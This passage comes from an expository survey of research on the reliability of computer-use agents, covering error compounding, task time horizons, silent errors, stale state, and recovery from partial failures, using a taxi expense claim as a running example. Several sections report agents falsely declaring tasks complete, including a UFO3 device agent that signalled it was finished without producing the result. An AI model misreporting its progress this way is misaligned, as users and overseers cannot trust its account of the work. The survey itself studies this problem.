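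An error can also cause more errors. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave the model a dictionary that assigns numbers to common words. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time, which implies an average accuracy of at most about 95.5% per turn.

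To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues replaced each model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, accuracy was still lower than at the start, presumably because the text was longer, but the largest models were nearly perfect. Adding errors to the history reduced accuracy further, even for the largest models. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning and suggest that it arises because models learn to continue a text in the most likely way.

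Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering didn't show self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The leading models on OSWorld 2.0 also reason before they act, so the effect may explain few of their failures. Adding up numbers is also much simpler than operating several applications, where an agent may have more than one correct way to proceed.

Removing past errors from the history helped the models that don't reason first. But *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), a paper on small models that repeat failed calls, points out that this also discards the diagnosis of what went wrong.

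Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested whether editing the history of a tool-using agent helps after an error. They paused 319 runs in which an agent had saved a wrong value, then edited the history and had another model continue. The model got 66% of the remaining items right when they added a truthful note about the mistake and the correct value, compared with 51% when the note was uninformative. Rewriting the history as if the agent had entered the correct value lowered the share from 50% to 44%, because the wrong value was still in the system and the model had less reason to look for it.

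For the taxi claim, the agent would do better with a history that shows it typed $48 by mistake than with one edited to show $43 while the form still contains $48.

### The half-life of an agent

Step counts depend on how an agent works, so some researchers measure a task by how long it takes a person. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the research non-profit METR fits a curve to each model's success rate on tasks of different lengths. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. METR (2026) found that the longest horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019.

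Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, noticed that a very simple rule fits these data about as well as METR's curve. It assumes that the agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work, which survival analysts call a constant hazard. If $T_{50}$ is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length $t$ is

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}.$$

This has the same form as $p^n$, with minutes in place of steps, and $T_{50}$ works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two. For an 80% chance of success, the task can be only about a third as long as $T_{50}$, and for a 99% chance, about a seventieth as long.

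METR measured a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The 80% horizon was therefore about a quarter of the 50% horizon, which Ord considered close enough to a third given the noise in the data.

People fit the half-life rule less well. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours and more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. A half-life of 1.5 hours implies a success rate of only about 0.4% at 12 hours (Ord's article gives 6.25%, which is the figure for six hours). Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the data may combine people of different abilities.

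Jacob Hilton proposed a different explanation in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*. Longer tasks are more likely to contain one especially hard part, and the agent fails if that part is beyond its ability. Under some simple assumptions, the chance of success is $T_{50}/(T_{50}+t)$. This predicts an 80% horizon of a quarter of $T_{50}$, which is closer to the Claude figure. It also predicts a one-in-three chance of success on a task twice as long as $T_{50}$, compared with one in four under Ord's rule.

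If Ord is right, every extra routine step in the expense claim adds risk. On Hilton's account, extra easy steps matter little, and a developer should work on the agent's performance at the hardest part, perhaps reading the blurred receipt. Hilton acknowledges that agents also fail on easier parts and that a complete model would combine both explanations.

Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data with a curve that lets the hazard change over time:

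$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}.$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if $k = 1$, falls if $k$ is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. Hamilton estimated a $k$ of 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and 0.37 for people. This persuaded Ord that agents probably don't have a constant hazard after all, as he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* in February 2026. With $k = 0.6$, an agent has a 35% chance of success on a task twice as long as its 50% horizon, which is better than the half-life rule predicts, but it does worse than the rule predicts on short tasks.

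Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the data about equally well at middle levels of reliability but differ greatly at high ones. According to Ord, the 99% time horizon is 20 times shorter under Hamilton's curve than under METR's. The time-horizon data therefore give very little guidance to a company that wants an agent to file claims correctly 99 times out of 100.

The time a task takes a human may also be a poor measure of its difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks. They found that difficulty hardly increased between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, then rose steadily for longer tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

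A more basic objection is that a falling curve doesn't show that the hazard falls within a task. Suppose that at every length, half the tasks have a half-life of 10 minutes and the rest have one of 160 minutes. The overall success rate drops by 27 points over the first 10 minutes of task length, but by less than 2 points between 80 and 90 minutes. The hazard is constant within each task, but by 80 minutes the hard tasks contribute almost no successes. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that curves like Hamilton's can't rule it out.

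### Succeeding every time

Someone who gives an agent the same job every month needs it to succeed repeatedly. Researchers measure this with pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds on all of $k$ separate tries at a task. It is much stricter than the best-of-three scores that some companies publish. If the agent's chance of success on task $i$ is $q_i$ and there are $N$ tasks,

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{q_1^k + q_2^k + \cdots + q_N^k}{N}.$$

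An agent's chance of completing a whole series of tasks correctly depends on how its failures are distributed as well as on its average success rate. Suppose an expense agent files 90% of claims correctly, and each employee submits one claim a month. If every claim independently has a 90% chance of success, only about 28% of employees will have all twelve of their claims filed correctly in a year. But if the agent always succeeds for nine employees out of ten and always fails for the tenth, 90% of employees will. The second agent is also easier to manage, because the company can find out whose claims it can't handle.

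Whether a real agent succeeds depends partly on the task and partly on chance. On τ-bench, a 2024 test of customer-service tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 61% of the time on a single try, but succeeded on all eight tries for only 25% of tasks, according to *Beyond pass@1* (2026). If every task had been equally hard, the second figure would have been about 2%. Nguyen and Fithian found that in METR's data, repeated runs of one model on one task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent.

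An agent may repeat an error it has already repaired. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) describes a test of agents on 185 tasks they had previously failed. Ordinary retrying solved 9.7% of the tasks in all three later encounters, compared with 18.9% for a system that stored lessons from its repairs.

Zhao used repeated runs to test whether the hazard changes during a task. If the hazard is constant, completing a 30-minute task twice is as hard as completing one 60-minute task. If it rises during a task, the two short runs are easier, and if it falls, they are harder. In Zhao's analysis of METR's data, no model showed clear evidence of a falling hazard. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, the evidence pointed to a rising hazard.

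In the newer data, the result for the strongest models disappeared when Zhao included only tasks with measured, rather than estimated, human completion times. Even a clear result could mean either that errors build up during a task or that task difficulty grows faster than the time people take. Researchers would need to test agents on shorter and longer versions of the same task to tell these explanations apart.

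### Silent errors at application boundaries

The software reports some errors, as when the claims website rejects a form with no amount. Other errors go unreported. If the agent enters $48 instead of $43, it gets no warning because both amounts are valid input.

The repair rate $r$ is therefore an average of two different rates. If a share $v$ of errors is visible, and the agent repairs visible errors at rate $r_v$ and silent ones at rate $r_s$,

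$$r = v\,r_v + (1-v)\,r_s.$$

An agent with $p = 0.99$ that repairs 90% of visible errors and 10% of silent ones would complete about 20% of 318-step tasks if half its errors were visible, and 11% if only a quarter were. With these invented rates, repairing more of the silent errors would help most. When half the errors are visible, repairing all the visible ones would raise success only to 24%, while repairing half the silent ones would raise it to 38%.

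Errors are more likely to go unnoticed when an agent copies a value between applications, because the copy loses its link to the source. Within one spreadsheet, a formula can refer to the cell where the agent entered the fare, so correcting that cell also corrects the total. If the agent copies the fare into a web form, the copy is not linked to the cell. If the fare was already wrong, the form and the spreadsheet will match, so comparing them would seem to confirm the $48 fare.

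A false success message can make an agent less likely to complete its task. Pakhomov and colleagues ran a second experiment in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps. They paused agents just after an attempted change to an app's data, then varied whether the change had taken effect and whether the agent received a message of success or failure. When the change had not taken effect, the models that continued the work completed 45% of tasks after an accurate failure message and 28% after a false success message.

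The researchers created those false messages themselves. In the original AppWorld runs, every change reported as successful had taken effect. But an accurate message can also mislead. In the runs they drew on for their first experiment, agents declared 1,074 tasks done. In 393 of those tasks, the system held a wrong value that the agent had entered and a message had accurately confirmed as saved.

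Silent errors also occur within a single document. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), leading models from early 2026 corrupted an average of 25% of a document's content by the end of a long series of edits. The errors were rare but severe. Agents probably repair fewer errors after copying a value between applications than within one, because of how applications check their input, but no study cited here measures the difference.

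A separate agent can check the work for silent errors. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a manager assigns one subtask at a time, an executor carries it out, and an auditor inspects the result but cannot change it. The auditor sees the executor's report but not its reasoning, and the manager marks work as complete only if the auditor finds evidence for it. On a 34-task subset of OSWorld 2.0, the system raised Claude Opus 4.7's strict success rate from 20.0% to 34.3%.

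The system also starts each subtask with a fresh history and revises its plan after every audit, so the auditor may account for only part of the improvement. The auditor's value also depends on what it inspects. If it looks only at the claim form, it will find a complete, correctly submitted claim for $48 and miss the error, which it can find only by opening the receipt.

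## Keeping track of state across applications and devices

In the taxi claim, no application has a record of the whole task, so the agent has to keep track of four things until it finishes.

| What the agent must keep track of | In the expense claim | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| What it read, and where | The receipt photo on the phone shows $43 | It takes $34 from an older spreadsheet row and treats it as the new fare |
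| What each device is for | The phone supplies the receipt, and the laptop holds the spreadsheet | It creates a new spreadsheet on the phone, which it used last |
| Which outputs already exist | The website has a draft claim | It starts a second draft and submits both |
| Which conditions remain | The spreadsheet still has no row for this trip | It sees "Claim submitted" and stops |

The source of a fact matters as well as its value. An agent that stores only the number 43 can't determine whether it came from the receipt or from an old row, and has no record of where to check it.

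The agent can infer the device roles and most of the conditions from the employee's request, but the facts and outputs are in applications that other people and programs can change. An agent can therefore fail by losing information or by relying on information that is out of date.

### DevicesWorld

DevicesWorld, the benchmark in which Li and colleagues defined joint state, tests whether agents can keep track of it. Its 6,140 tasks use Android phones, Linux computers and a simulated smart home with 11 types of appliance. A task can involve up to four devices, including two of the same kind. One of the harder tasks requires a note on a phone, a data file on a Linux computer and a scheduled operation in the smart home.

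The researchers tested five systems on a fixed selection of these tasks. Four were models that controlled the devices directly, and the fifth was UFO3, Microsoft's orchestrator, using GPT-5.5.

| System | Strict success | Partial score | Average steps | Tasks on which it ran out of steps or time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UFO3 | 12.5% | 21.2% | 25.4 | 38.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.0% | 26.2% | 22.1 | 22.0% |
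| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 12.0% | 25.2% | 26.0 | 33.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.5% | 21.3% | 26.0 | 35.0% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 9.5% | 20.1% | 33.5 | 56.0% |

No system completed any task that used phones, computers and the smart home together. The ranking means little, because the percentages are consistent with a selection of 200 tasks, and if that many were used, only six tasks separate the best system from the worst.

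Only about 28.7% of failed runs met any of the scoring conditions. On OSWorld 2.0, by contrast, the best agents met over half of the conditions.

In 58.3% of failed runs, the agent declared the task complete when it wasn't, and in the other 41.7% it ran out of steps or time. Li and colleagues attributed each failed run to one main cause, the earliest serious mistake that led to the failure.

| How the run ended | Main cause | Share of runs that ended this way |
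|---|---|---|
| Ran out of steps or time | Never found information it needed | 44.6% |
| | Had the information but couldn't create, save or send the result | 34.9% |
| | Didn't recover after an explicit error | 20.5% |
| Declared completion | Produced the output, but with wrong contents or settings | 45.1% |
| | Worked on every device but left conditions unmet on at least two | 25.7% |
| | Skipped a required part, put a result in the wrong place, or didn't confirm that it had been saved | 29.2% |

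An agent can put a result in the wrong place because of device-role confusion, in which it knows what to produce but mixes up the device that supplies the information with the one that should receive the result. In one pattern, the agent saved its output next to the source file on one Linux computer when the output belonged on another. Li and colleagues suggest that as a run gets longer, the agent goes by the device it used most recently instead of the one the user named. If an employee has a work phone and a personal phone, the agent could save her expense note on the wrong one.

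This kind of error was fairly rare as the main cause of a false completion. It was most common for Claude Opus 4.8, at 11.0% of false completions, or about 12 runs. The true frequency may be higher, because a run in which the agent misread a value and later chose the wrong phone counts only as a wrong value.

Wrong contents were the most common cause of false completions for every system. Agents often checked that a file existed or that a command had succeeded, but not what the file contained. In UFO3, a value could also change between the planner and the device agent, because each reworded it when passing it on.

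UFO3 skipped parts of the task more often than the other systems did, in 20.4% of its false completions. Sometimes the planner never created a subtask for a required result. In other runs, a device agent reported that it hadn't produced the result but still signalled that it was finished, and the planner counted the subtask as done. Writing down a plan therefore helps only if the plan covers the whole request and the agent updates it based on evidence.

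### How far the DevicesWorld results generalise

All the models date from mid-2026 or earlier. Their successors complete considerably more of OSWorld 2.0, so they would probably do better here too.

The test also caused some of the forgetting by limiting the history that agents could see. The four models that directly controlled the devices saw only the current screens, the result of the last action and a text history of the last ten steps. Their runs averaged between 22 and 34 steps. A fare that an agent read at step 3 would have dropped out of the history by step 14 unless the agent had repeated it or stored it somewhere. UFO3 organises its history differently and did no better overall, which suggests that the ten-step window wasn't the main problem, but UFO3 differs from the other systems in too many other ways to be sure.

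Each run was limited to 50 steps. Li and colleagues argue that agents that ran out of steps needed better strategies rather than more steps, because many kept repeating failed searches. That conclusion may be premature, since a higher step limit helped Claude Opus 4.7 a lot on OSWorld 2.0.

The researchers warn against blaming every failure on coordination between devices. In one task, an agent read a policy and a spreadsheet on a Linux computer but never began to update the file because it couldn't find a time in the phone's calendar. The error happened entirely on the phone, though it stopped the work on the computer.

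### Measuring what agents remember

In *MemGUI-Bench*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) test memory more directly. They gave 11 phone agents 128 tasks in 26 Android apps, and 115 of the tasks require the agent to remember information from earlier screens. In one task, the agent finds an apartment in one app, looks up a company's address in a second, works out the commute in a third and writes the result in a notes app.

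Their measure of memory is the information retention rate:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{\text{required pieces of information the agent recalled and used correctly}}{\text{all required pieces of information}}.$$

An agent that has to copy three headlines and gets two right has a retention rate of 67%, although it fails the task. The two agents with the highest overall success rates, M3A and Agent-S2, had these results on a single try:

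| Apps in the task | Tasks | M3A success | M3A retention | Agent-S2 success | Agent-S2 retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 46.4% | 31.7% | 50.0% | 51.7% |
| 2 | 56 | 28.6% | 43.8% | 19.6% | 37.6% |
| 3 | 34 | 29.4% | 35.9% | 26.5% | 38.9% |
| 4 | 10 | 30.0% | 37.5% | 10.0% | 33.3% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that moving information between apps is the main bottleneck for memory, but their figures support a weaker claim. M3A's success rate fell between one app and two, then stayed level. Its retention was higher on tasks with several apps than on tasks with one, so forgetting can't explain why it completed a smaller share of them. Agent-S2's results fit the conclusion better, but its 10% success rate on four-app tasks is based on one success in ten tasks. The breakdown also doesn't separate the effect of the number of apps from the effect of task length.

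Another experiment shows more clearly that memory matters. On a subset of 40 tasks, the researchers removed the part of M3A that summarises earlier steps. Success fell from 32.5% to 2.5%, and retention fell to zero. When they let M3A keep its whole conversation, success on all 128 tasks rose from 32.8% to 51.6%. The underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, could therefore use much more of the history than M3A normally gave it. At least some of the forgetting in agents of early 2026 came from the software around the model.

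### Task records

Keeping the full history is the simplest way to prevent forgetting, but the model then has to process more text at every step and find the one fare it needs among hundreds of old screens. The alternative is to keep an explicit task record. Li and colleagues recommend listing each device's role, the facts found so far with their sources and destinations, and the remaining parts of the task. The entry for the taxi fare could give the amount, the receipt photo it came from, the time the agent read it, and whether the agent has copied it to the spreadsheet and the claim form.

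In *MemGUI-Agent*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a phone agent that keeps such a record itself. At each step, the model summarises finished work and describes what is on the screen. It can also add, change or delete a stored fact, which it has to write out in full (the actual price, for example, not "the price seen earlier"). Storing a fact uses up a step in which the agent does nothing on the phone.

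With Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking, this design completed 37.5% of MemGUI-Bench tasks on a single try, compared with 24.2% when the model only accumulated a log. On the 40-task subset, adding only the stored facts raised success from 5.0% to 17.5%, and the full design reached 40.0%. Retention rose from 19.5% to 51.0%.

The subset probably exaggerates the benefit. The full design completed 17 more of the 128 tasks than the log did, and 14 more of the 40 in the subset. If both comparisons use the same runs, the full design completed only three more of the other 88 tasks. M3A with its full conversation also did better than this design, at 51.6%, although it used a different model. These experiments don't show that a record works better than a full history.

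Some models also lack the skill to keep a record. The same instructions lowered the success rate of all three smaller Qwen models tested, and of another version of the large one. An 8-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 9.4% to 23.4% after it was trained on 2,956 successful runs. The savings in text were modest. By step 150, they were about 1,500 input tokens (word fragments) per step.

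*Unified Agent* offers a direct comparison between a compact record and a full history. Its record has three parts: signs of which device the user has been using, facts the user has stated, and the user's latest request. If $S_t$ is the record after step $t$ and $O_t$ is the new observation, the agent first updates the record and then uses both to choose an action $a_t$:

$$S_t = U(S_{t-1}, O_t), \qquad a_t = D(S_t, O_t).$$

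One study tested an agent on 200 simulated scenes in a home. In a typical scene, a user compares restaurants on several devices and later asks the agent to book "the restaurant I've been looking at". The agent has to identify the device, understand the request, recall the relevant facts, choose which device should respond and decide what to do next.

The compact record scored 0.668 on average across these five decisions, compared with 0.613 for the full history, which grew to 11 times the record's size. The compact record's whole advantage came from choosing the next action, where it scored 0.777 and the full history scored 0.472. The full history was slightly ahead on average across the other four decisions. A version that carried forward the model's own notes scored only 0.480 and was especially poor at recalling facts, so the structure of the record seems to matter.

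The agent in these tests didn't operate any apps, and the designers knew which kinds of information the questions would require. In real work, a record leaves out any information its designer didn't expect to be needed. If the record keeps only the total fare and the finance department later asks for the tip, the agent has to open the receipt again.

Elaborate memory systems can also be slow and use many tokens. Agent-S2, which stores lessons from earlier attempts as well as facts from the current one, used about 41,800 tokens and 27.5 seconds per step on MemGUI-Bench. M3A used about 13,000 tokens and 5.3 seconds. When Liu and colleagues limited the tokens available for each task, Agent-S2 completed none.

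A record also preserves any mistake the agent stores in it, such as a misread fare.

### Stale state and the time-of-check gap

Stale state is information that an agent still relies on after it has changed in the application it came from. Suppose an agent reads that taxi fares need cost code 310, and ten minutes later the finance department changes the code to 412. Even if the agent remembers 310 correctly, it can submit an invalid claim. Some tasks in OSWorld 2.0 include changes like this.

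Computer scientists call the underlying problem "time of check to time of use." A program checks something, the world changes, and the program acts as if the check still held. In older software, the gap often lasts a fraction of a second. It is much longer for an agent, because the model takes time to compute its next action after the check.

*Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) measured the time between screenshot and action in ten OSWorld tasks, using Claude Opus 4.6. The delay averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds.

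A change during the gap is harmless unless it affects what the action does. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, express this condition in terms of what an action refers to. Let $s_c$ be the state when the agent looks, $s_u$ the state when its action takes effect, and $B(a, s)$ the button or value that action $a$ refers to in state $s$. The action goes wrong if

$$B(a, s_c) \neq B(a, s_u).$$

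An agent may decide to click where it sees an "attach receipt" button. If a banner then loads and pushes the page down, the click will land on something else.

The length of the gap affects the risk. If relevant changes occur at random at an average rate $\lambda$, the chance of at least one during a gap of length $\Delta$ is

$$P = 1 - e^{-\lambda\Delta}.$$

Something that changes every ten minutes on average has about a 1% chance of changing during Xu's average gap of 6.5 seconds. Over eight minutes, roughly the average length of GPT-5.5's runs in DevicesWorld, the chance is 55%. Facts that an agent carries from one application to another are therefore much more likely to have changed than the button it is about to click. The formula doesn't apply to changes made by an attacker, who can choose when to make them.

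Timing can cause an action to fail in several ways. Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, distinguish four, which in the expense claim could look like this:

- **Missed:** a notice about the new cost code appears and vanishes between two screenshots.
- **Stale:** a newer verification code is already on the phone, but the agent types the old one.
- **Invalidated:** the code is valid when the agent commits to typing it and expires before the website receives it.
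- **Late:** the claims website has closed the session by the time the form arrives.

A faster model would help with the last two. To catch the notice, the agent would have to watch the screen while it thinks, and to avoid the stale code, it would have to use what it sees before it acts.

### Tests on language-model agents

*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) was the first study of this problem in language-model agents. It examined 66 tasks involving banking, travel, team chat and office work, and found 56 in which one tool call reads something and a later call assumes that it hasn't changed. This count shows how common the opportunity for this problem is, but not how often such a change would occur in practice.

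They then tried three defences with GPT-4o. Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky plans only reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. A monitor that looked for risky pairs of tool calls detected only 25% of them in the reference solutions and 14% in the agent's own plans. Combining two calls into a single tool cut the time between them from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. With all three defences, the share of completed runs that contained the pattern fell from 12% to 8%.

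Research on the problem was still sparse a year later. In July 2026, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* listed only two papers in this category: the one by Lilienthal and Hong and the browser study by Jiang and colleagues.

Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on nine constructed web pages and five real websites. Some pages changed their layout while the agent was computing its next action, some changed a price or stock level, and others contained a code or puzzle that expired. Every agent failed every test with changed data or an expiring code or puzzle. Three agents passed all the layout tests because they select a button by its identity in the page's code rather than by its position on the screen. If the button is gone, their action usually fails instead of clicking something else.

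Agents can also have wrong information about the screen even when nothing has just changed. In *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026), 88 of 335 failures began with screen information that was out of date, referred to something nonexistent or didn't match the element the agent was trying to use. For example, a tool may keep describing a page while a dialog box covers it.

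### Checking again before acting

The most direct defence against stale state is to check the state again just before acting. Jiang and colleagues added a monitor that records changes to a web page while the model generates its next action. Immediately before the agent acts, the system checks this record. If the page has changed, the system cancels the action and alerts the user.

The researchers ran each of the 14 cases ten times. Without the monitor, the agent took a wrong action in every case, even when its instructions included a warning, but it took no wrong actions with the monitor. The check added less than 0.05 seconds per step and left a gap of about 0.13 seconds.

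But the experiment measured only whether the monitor stopped wrong actions, not whether the agent completed the task. Many pages change constantly for harmless reasons, such as a rotating advertisement, and the researchers acknowledge that the monitor can interrupt unnecessarily. If the agent had to ask the employee about every harmless change, it would save her little time.

Xu's defence for desktop agents compares the screen and the list of open windows with their earlier state. It blocked all 180 attempts to redirect a click by covering the screen or the button, with no false alarms, and took less than 0.1 seconds. It caught almost none of the attempts that altered a web page without changing its appearance. An agent that works in both a browser and desktop programs would need both this check and one that detects invisible changes to web pages.

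An agent that detects a change still has to decide how to respond. Chen and Wang compared three responses, with 100 trials of each. In one test, the agent had to type a code that the page replaced after two seconds. Typing the original code always failed. Running the model again on a new screenshot succeeded in 98 trials, and keeping the planned action but substituting the new code succeeded in all 100.

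Running the model again can also make things worse. When the target moved slowly, the original click hit every time, but a second run of the model took so long that the new click always missed. The second run added as much as 6.1 seconds, while updating the click took about a thousandth of a second. However, the quick update has to be built for each type of task, and it works only if the agent's decision is still right. An update is enough when there is a new verification code, but if a new rule excludes taxi fares, the agent has to reconsider the claim.

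All of these checks cover only the screen or page where the agent is about to act. When the agent presses "submit" on the claims website, a monitor on that page can't detect a new email about cost codes, so the agent has to return to the mailbox to look for one. If reopening the latest email and coming back takes six actions at Xu's average of 6.5 seconds, the check adds about 40 seconds, and each action is another chance to make a mistake. It makes sense to recheck facts that are likely to change and would invalidate the claim if they did, such as the cost code, but not the amount printed on the receipt, which won't change.

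Even this leaves a short gap between reading the email and submitting the form. Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers could close such gaps within a page by accepting an action together with a condition, and carrying out the action only if the condition still holds. A claims website could do the same with its own data, for instance by rejecting a form based on an old version of the rules. The website can't make this check if the rules exist only in an email.

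### Checking again after writing

An agent also needs to confirm that its own changes took effect, because clicking "save" doesn't guarantee that the file was saved. In DevicesWorld, 19.7% of GPT-5.5's false completions came from declaring the task complete without checking that a result had been saved or sent.

One way to check whether an action worked is to compare the screen before and after it. *EchoPath* (2026) describes a verifier that counts a step as successful only if the expected result is visible or other evidence proves it. It has separate labels for steps that have made progress, are still pending or are blocked. Its instructions rule out indirect signs as proof, such as an icon showing that a program is running.

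A result can appear in an application and still contain errors, so after submitting a taxi expense claim, the agent should open the stored claim and compare the amount with the receipt.

Jiang and colleagues point out that having a model judge each result requires another observation and another model call, and that the model's verdicts can vary between runs. Checking every click this way could roughly double the number of calls. An agent could avoid many of the extra calls by checking only the steps that other work depends on, such as saving the spreadsheet or submitting the claim.

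These checks go out of date as well. The spreadsheet row that the agent confirmed at step 20 may be gone by step 60 if the employee restores an older copy of the file. Li and colleagues therefore recommend a final review of every device before the agent declares the task complete, to check that each result exists, is in the right place, has the right contents and agrees with the others. For the expense claim, the agent would recheck the phone, laptop, website and mailbox. It should do as much of this as possible before it presses "submit", because a review afterwards can't prevent it from submitting the wrong amount.

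## Partial failure, recovery and actions that cannot be undone

A partial failure leaves some of a task's applications changed and others unchanged. Suppose the agent adds a taxi fare to a spreadsheet, marks the row as claimed and then loses its connection before it submits the expense form. The spreadsheet now shows a claim that the finance department never received. Neither program reports an error, because the data in each is valid.

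A task that makes four separate changes can end in 16 different states, because each change may or may not have happened. Only two of those states are clean, the one where all four changes happened and the one where none did. An agent that always works in the same order and stops at the first failure can leave only three unfinished states, which makes the repair easier to plan.

### Why applications do not share a transaction

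An operation is atomic if it either takes effect completely or has no effect. Databases offer atomicity through transactions. A program groups several changes, and the database keeps what it needs to reverse them until the program commits the group. If a bank's computer fails while moving money between two accounts in one database, the database restores both balances.

Two-phase commit lets several databases share a transaction. A coordinator sends each database a request to prepare its change, and each one locks the affected data and guarantees that it can finish. If they all give this guarantee, the coordinator sends them a command to commit. Otherwise it sends them a command to cancel.

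A mailbox, a spreadsheet and a claims website generally offer outside programs no "prepare" step. Their operators have little reason to add one, since they would have to keep records locked while waiting for an outside agent. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that the owner of a service controls its data, so an agent can change that data only through the functions the service provides, which may include neither snapshots nor an undo.

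### A claim submitted twice

Suppose the agent presses "submit" and the claims website doesn't respond. The request may never have arrived, the website may still be processing it, or the website may have recorded the claim but its reply was lost. The agent sees the same timeout in each case. If the probability that the claim went through is $q$, pressing "submit" again creates a duplicate with probability $q$, and giving up leaves the employee without a claim with probability $1-q$. A more capable model faces the same choice unless it can get more information from the website.

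Retrying is safe when the operation is idempotent, meaning that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. If $f(s)$ is the state that results from applying operation $f$ to state $s$, then

$$f(f(s)) = f(s).$$

Setting the amount on a form to $43 is idempotent, meaning that repeating it has no further effect, but creating a new claim is not. A website can make submission idempotent by accepting a unique key with each request. If a second request arrives with the same key, the website returns the result of the first one without creating another claim.

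*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model retrying a request may write a new reference number, whereas an ordinary program stores the original and sends it again. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to pay Bob $500. The payment goes through, but the agent then crashes, and its software restores it to a checkpoint (a saved copy of its state) from just before the payment. The agent pays again under a new reference number, so the bank treats the request as a new transaction and Bob receives $1,000 in total.

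The researchers tested this with a simulated bank and an agent running on Qwen3-32B. The agent made a duplicate payment in all ten trials with a restored checkpoint and in none of the ten trials without one. They placed the checkpoint where it would do harm, so the result doesn't show how often duplicates occur in practice. But they also found user reports of repeated or leftover effects in all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed, including resent emails in one and repeated charges in another.

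The software around the model can prevent this by generating the key itself and storing it somewhere that the checkpoint doesn't overwrite. An agent that works through the graphical interface usually can't supply a key, so it should check the list of submitted claims before trying again. If the claim isn't there, it should wait and check once more in case the website is slow. The website could also reject a second claim for the same receipt. *Agent libOS* (2026) reviews several systems that promise reliable outside actions and finds that each relies on an explicit mechanism, such as idempotence supplied by the application or a record of completed operations.

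### Sagas and compensating actions

Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga in 1987 as a substitute for one long transaction. A saga divides the work into smaller transactions $T_1, \ldots, T_n$, each within a single system, and pairs them with compensating actions $C_1, C_2, \ldots$ that reverse their effects. If step $T_{j+1}$ fails, the system runs the compensations for the completed steps in reverse order:

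$$T_1, T_2, \ldots, T_j, C_j, \ldots, C_2, C_1.$$

*Accompanist* (2026) gives the example of an online purchase. One service reserves the product, and another takes the payment. If the customer has too little money, the saga cancels the reservation. Either every step eventually succeeds or the system rolls all of them back.

For the taxi claim, some steps have better compensations than others:

| Step | Compensating action | What may remain |
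|---|---|---|
| Add the spreadsheet row | Delete the row | Nothing, unless someone has already used the total |
| Create a draft claim | Delete the draft | An entry in the website's log |
| Request a verification code | None | A text message with a code that expires |
| Submit the claim | Withdraw it, if the website allows | The finance department may already have paid it |
| Email the receipt to a manager | Send a correction | The manager still has the receipt |

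A saga gives weaker protection than a transaction. Other people can see the intermediate states, so a manager could copy the spreadsheet total before the agent deletes the row. A compensation can also fail, which leaves the agent with a second partial failure.

An agent should therefore do the reversible work first and submit the claim as late as possible, so that an earlier failure is easy to clean up. The only steps left after submission should be ones it can safely repeat until they succeed, such as setting the row's status to "claimed".

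*SagaLLM* (2025) gives language-model agents compensating operations, which reverse the effects of earlier ones. The system can reverse a single failed operation, or use a record of dependencies between steps to reverse a whole workflow. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticizes SagaLLM for relying on the language model to find the compensating operation and its inputs, because the model can make mistakes in the repair as well as in the task. Developers could pair each operation with its compensating operation in advance for connectors with a fixed set of functions, but no such list covers every button on every website.

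### Finding another route: OctoNest

An agent can often get past a failure without undoing anything, by completing the step another way. Yao and colleagues built their OctoNest system around the difference between a blocked modality, such as the command line or the graphical interface, and a blocked device. If the command line on a laptop has read-only access to a spreadsheet, the agent may still be able to edit the file through the graphical interface. If the laptop has lost its network connection, no modality on it can submit a web form, so another device has to take over.

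Let $\mathcal{R}_d(g)$ be the set of ways to complete subtask $g$ on device $d$ in its current state. A modality is blocked if one route fails but $\mathcal{R}_d(g)$ still contains another. The device is blocked for that subtask if

$$\mathcal{R}_d(g) = \varnothing,$$

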